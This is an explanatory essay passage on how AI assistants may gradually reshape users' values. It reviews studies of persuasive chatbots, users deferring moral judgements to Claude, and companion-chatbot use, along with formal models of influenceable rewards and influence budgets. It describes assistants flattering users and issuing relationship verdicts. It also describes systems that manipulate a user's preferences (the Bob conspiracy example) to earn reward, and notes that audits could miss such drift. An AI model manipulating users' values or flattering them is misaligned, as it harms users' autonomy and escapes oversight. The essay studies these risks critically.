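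These results are fairly reassuring about hidden political campaigns, though Velez and colleagues note that a determined company could go further than they did, for instance by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to. They are less reassuring for the man with the assistant, even though nobody is campaigning against his choir. How he spends his evenings comes up whenever he plans his week, whereas basic income came up in about 3 percent of conversations. The experiment shows that researchers can measure the effects of an assistant's suggestions if they keep a comparison group, but it doesn't show that frequent small suggestions would change him more than rare ones.

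### People who ask to be told

Some users defer to an assistant's judgement without being persuaded to. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during a week in December 2025. They looked for, among other things, "value judgment distortion potential", meaning that a user was leaving moral questions to the assistant. In mild cases a user occasionally asks what the assistant thinks about a question of values, while in severe cases a user does so systematically and says things like "I only trust your ethical guidance".

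Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations and mild ones in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative figure, that would mean about 48,000 severe cases a day. In one typical pattern, people with relationship troubles repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, and the assistant called their partners toxic or told the users to leave. Users seldom argued with these verdicts.

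The researchers found no conversation in this sample showing that a user's value judgements had actually become distorted. They could hardly have found one, because they looked at each conversation separately and counted a distortion only if the user recognised it during that conversation. They did find people acting against their own values, in about 1 conversation in 5,500. Some had sent a message that the assistant wrote for them and then come back to say "it wasn't me". A man who was gradually losing interest in singing, for example, would have left no such trace, because he would have had nothing to regret.

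Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. This may only mean that people like a straight answer, and users gave the ratings at the time, not years later. Still, it suggests that a company can't rely on users' approval to detect when it is making too many decisions for them. Developers use scores based on such approval to train assistants. When the researchers used a scoring model of this kind to pick answers, it didn't change how many answers made a judgement for the user.

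### Longer use

The man's five years are more like the experience of people who keep an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Sustained use predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. This seems very like the man's situation, but the survey can't show that the chatbots were the cause. People who are losing touch with friends for some other reason may turn to a companion, and nearly two thirds of the original group didn't answer the second time.

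*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) addresses the first of these problems by assigning people at random either to chat with Replika, the most popular companion chatbot in the United States, or to play games without AI. The experiment lasted three weeks, with daily checks that people were doing as they had agreed, and tested whether the chatbot would harm or help their social health and relationships. Earlier work suggests that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form, so three weeks is long enough for one to begin, but it is too short for the change the man faces. Relationships are also only part of what he could lose, since he might keep seeing his friends every month while caring less and less about them.

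No study here shows an irreversible change, and the changes researchers measured look easy to undo. If five minutes of conversation can lower a rating by half a point, another five minutes could presumably raise it again. The danger for the man is that he won't want to return to his old life, which is harder to detect because nobody can see whether he wants it until he has a real chance to go back. To detect this, researchers could give an assistant to half of a large group for a year or more, take it away, and then compare how the two halves choose to spend their evenings.

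### Which of a person's preferences should an assistant serve?

Suppose a company wants to protect a user and tells its engineers to build an assistant that serves his preferences. The engineers have to decide which preferences to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) began the formal treatment of this problem. Engineers usually train AI systems with a reward function, a rule that scores the system's actions, and assume that the rule stays the same. In the paper, the rule depends on the user's state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

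In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. As he is now, Bob would value a day of conspiracy theories at −100. But a single day turns him into a believer, who then values each further day at 100. A day when the system leaves him alone is worth 0. The table gives the total score for showing him conspiracy theories every day.

| Preferences that set the score | One day | Three days |
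|---|---|---|
| The ones Bob has at the start | −100 | −300 |
| The ones he has each day | −100 | 100 |
| The ones he has at the end | 100 | 300 |

A system built to serve Bob's initial preferences leaves him alone. A system that serves whatever preferences he has each day also leaves him alone if it plans only one day ahead, but if it plans three days ahead, it converts him, accepting one bad day in return for two good ones. A system that serves his final preferences converts him even if it has only one day, because he will be pleased by the end of it.

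Serving Bob's initial preferences works best here only because he starts out sensible. If he had started out believing conspiracy theories, the system would have kept feeding them to him, and if he had recovered, it would have drawn him back in. Serving initial preferences can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that served that ambition would push him into writing poetry and keep him at it long after he had come to hate it.

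These rules resemble what companies already do. A company whose recommendation system maximises clicks roughly serves people's preferences from one moment to the next. Developers who train a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers are closer to serving final preferences, which may help explain why chatbots flatter people. Carroll and colleagues say these comparisons depend on some simplification.

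They compared eight rules and found a fault in each. The most cautious, which they proposed themselves, lets a system act only if every version of the person that it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. In Bob's case, that means doing nothing. The rule would also forbid the man's assistant, because by his present preferences life with it is worth 4 and life with the choir is worth 10. But it might also forbid an assistant that only reminded him about rehearsals. If there is any chance that he'll stop liking the choir, a later self would find the reminders a nuisance, and that one objection is enough.

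### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that assistants will always influence their users, so they propose limiting the influence instead of forbidding it. They compare the user's preferences with those the user would have had under some baseline, such as a life without the assistant. They want the gap between the two in each month t, Δ(t), to stay under a ceiling δ, and the sum of the gaps over all months to stay within a budget B.

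Suppose the man rates the importance of the choir at 9 out of 10 and would have kept that rating without the assistant. With it, his rating falls by 0.1 a month, so the gap is 0.1 in the first month, 0.2 in the second, and 1 in the tenth. If the ceiling δ is 1 and the budget B is 5, the total of the monthly gaps goes over the budget in the tenth month, when it reaches 5.5, and the gap goes over the ceiling in the eleventh. At that point, the assistant would have to start behaving differently.

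Adding up the monthly gaps counts a lasting change again every month. A gap of only 0.2 adds up to 12 over five years, the same total as a gap of 3 that lasts four months. This seems reasonable if the harm depends on how long somebody lives with altered values.

Kanwal and Tran intend the ceiling to limit the speed of change, but they define it as a limit on distance from the baseline. With a ceiling of 1, an assistant could lower the man's rating from 9 to 8.1 in one month without exceeding it. A drift of 0.02 a month, which he would be much less likely to notice, would exceed it after a little over four years. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the distance grows each month.

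The larger difficulty is the baseline, because the man will live only one of the two lives, with the assistant or without it. Suppose he uses it and his rating falls from 9 to 5 in five years. If his rating would have stayed at 9 without the assistant, the assistant is responsible for 4 points of the fall. If the choir was getting worse and his rating would have fallen to 7 anyway, the assistant is responsible for 2. If he would have spent his evenings on social media instead and ended up at 5.5, it is responsible for half a point. The assistant's maker would presumably favour the last comparison.

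Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open. They suggest as little intervention as possible for some uses and, for teaching, perhaps what a human tutor would have done. They admit that a baseline without intervention is a poor standard when a person's existing preferences come from something harmful, such as addiction. Under that baseline, an assistant that helped a heavy gambler lose interest in betting would soon use up its budget for changing the user's preferences.

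For a large group, researchers can estimate the baseline by giving the assistant to some people and withholding it from others, as Velez and colleagues did with their altered version. But the formula compares average preferences. If an assistant made half its users devoted to their choirs and the other half indifferent, the average might stay the same even though nearly everybody had changed.

Kanwal and Tran's other requirements include the user's approval of the result at the end. Alone, this would allow an assistant that brings about that approval itself, as Bob's system does, so it must be combined with the limits on influence. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) expects universal safety rules to keep the risks of personalised assistants manageable, but such rules are unlikely to flag a change like a man singing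 less.

### The assistant that keeps you as you were

An assistant can also do harm by keeping people's values from changing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind modelled this in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026). In their model, each person has an assistant with a picture of that person's values, which it updates with a delay. As circumstances change, people gradually move towards the values that suit the new circumstances, but the assistant pulls them back towards its out-of-date picture.

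In the simplest version, with one person and steady change, the person's values lag behind their circumstances by

(v / w) × (1 + α / λ),

where v is how fast circumstances change, w is how readily the person adapts, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how quickly it updates its picture. Without any pull, α is 0 and the lag is v / w. In the simulations, α and λ are both normally 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. If it updated five times as fast, it would add only a fifth. Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden upheavals, and the stronger the pull, the longer people took to recover.

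Some researchers describe a trap in which a person and an AI assistant agree with each other while both their views of the world become outdated. The agreement makes the person trust the assistant and keep using it. Flattery makes this worse by hiding how outdated the assistant's view has become.

The model contains no data about real users, and nobody has measured how strongly assistants pull people towards their old values. It also assumes that any circumstances have a best set of values and that people do better by moving towards it. Under a repressive government, the values that fit best may be ones a decent person should resist, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance is sometimes morally necessary. Still, the worry makes sense. If the woman who moved from Lisbon to Oslo had brought an assistant that knew her old habits, it might have kept finding her places that serve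 dinner at ten. That would have comforted her in the first month, but it might have slowed the change she is now glad of.

Kanwal and Tran's limits can cover this case too. If she would have changed without the assistant but stays the same with it, she is as far from the baseline as someone the assistant changed who would otherwise have stayed the same. But faster updating, the remedy Tomašev and colleagues favour, doesn't help the man. An assistant that instantly adopted each new preference would never hold him back, but it would stop taking the choir into account as soon as he stopped caring about it. He might do better with one that kept a record of what he used to care about and showed it to him at agreed times, without using it to steer him.

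### Asking again, stopping, and asking someone else

The man can agree in advance to a procedure for noticing an outcome, even though he can't consent to the outcome itself when nobody can describe it. The company could help by publishing something like the leaflet that comes with a medicine. If the company had kept a comparison group, it might tell him that people who used the assistant for a year were, say, 5 percentage points more likely to drop a hobby. That is more than he knows now, though it wouldn't predict what will happen to him.

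The simplest procedure is to ask him again. If the subscription ended every six months unless he renewed it, he could at least reconsider regularly. But Carroll and colleagues warn that asking a person again may not help once a system has changed what they want. Bob the believer, for example, will ask for more conspiracy theories. The man could renew ten times in five years, each time seeing hardly any change in himself since six months earlier.

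Renewal would work better if the user were shown a note he wrote on the first day, like the one the teacher could write before entering the convent. If he is asked only whether he is satisfied, he is likely to say yes. It is harder to dismiss a reminder that he once said he never wanted to miss a rehearsal and has now missed nine in a row. The best time to ask is probably in the first year or two, when the change is large enough to see and he still minds it.

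A break spent back at rehearsals can show him more than a question can, because it removes the influence for a while. The closest evidence that a break can change what people think is about social media and politics. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment before the 2018 US elections in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

The social media side experiment by Velez and colleagues gives a very rough idea of how long a break should be. About 60 percent of the effect was left after three weeks. If it kept shrinking at the same rate, about 22 percent would be left after nine weeks and 13 percent after twelve. Two measurements can't show that the rate would hold, and five years of daily use may have a longer-lasting effect than one paid conversation. But he would learn very little from a weekend without the assistant, and might learn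 a good deal from two or three months.

In the first week, he would mostly notice having to write his own emails, so he should wait until the end of the break to judge. Even then, the break can't restore everything, because the choir may have found another tenor and his friends may have stopped ringing.

If a company gave users breaks at random times, it could also compare those on a break with everyone else. That would give a rough estimate of the baseline Kanwal and Tran need, though a month without an assistant isn't the same as never having had one. Users would have to agree, and some would hate losing the assistant in a busy month.

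The remaining possibility is to ask independent auditors. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could regularly put the same questions to it and watch for changes. This should catch a company that starts campaigning, but it would probably miss what happens to the man. Telling him to skip rehearsal because he's tired is good advice on any one evening, so an auditor would find nothing wrong with it, but forty such evenings would end his singing. Someone would have to follow the same users for months to see that, which Sharma and colleagues couldn't do because they analysed each conversation separately to protect users' privacy.

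A friend from the choir could notice that he has stopped coming without reading any of his conversations. Like the teacher's sister, the friend may have a selfish reason to want him back. If the friend also uses an assistant every day, their standards may have shifted in the same direction as his, so he should ask at least one person who doesn't use one. He should choose them before he starts, because later he may prefer people who agree with him.

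Neither the friend nor an auditor should be able to cancel the subscription against the man's will. Ulysses contracts are for people whose illness temporarily distorts their judgement, but he never loses capacity, and by the fifth year he may have thought about it carefully and still prefer his quiet Thursdays.
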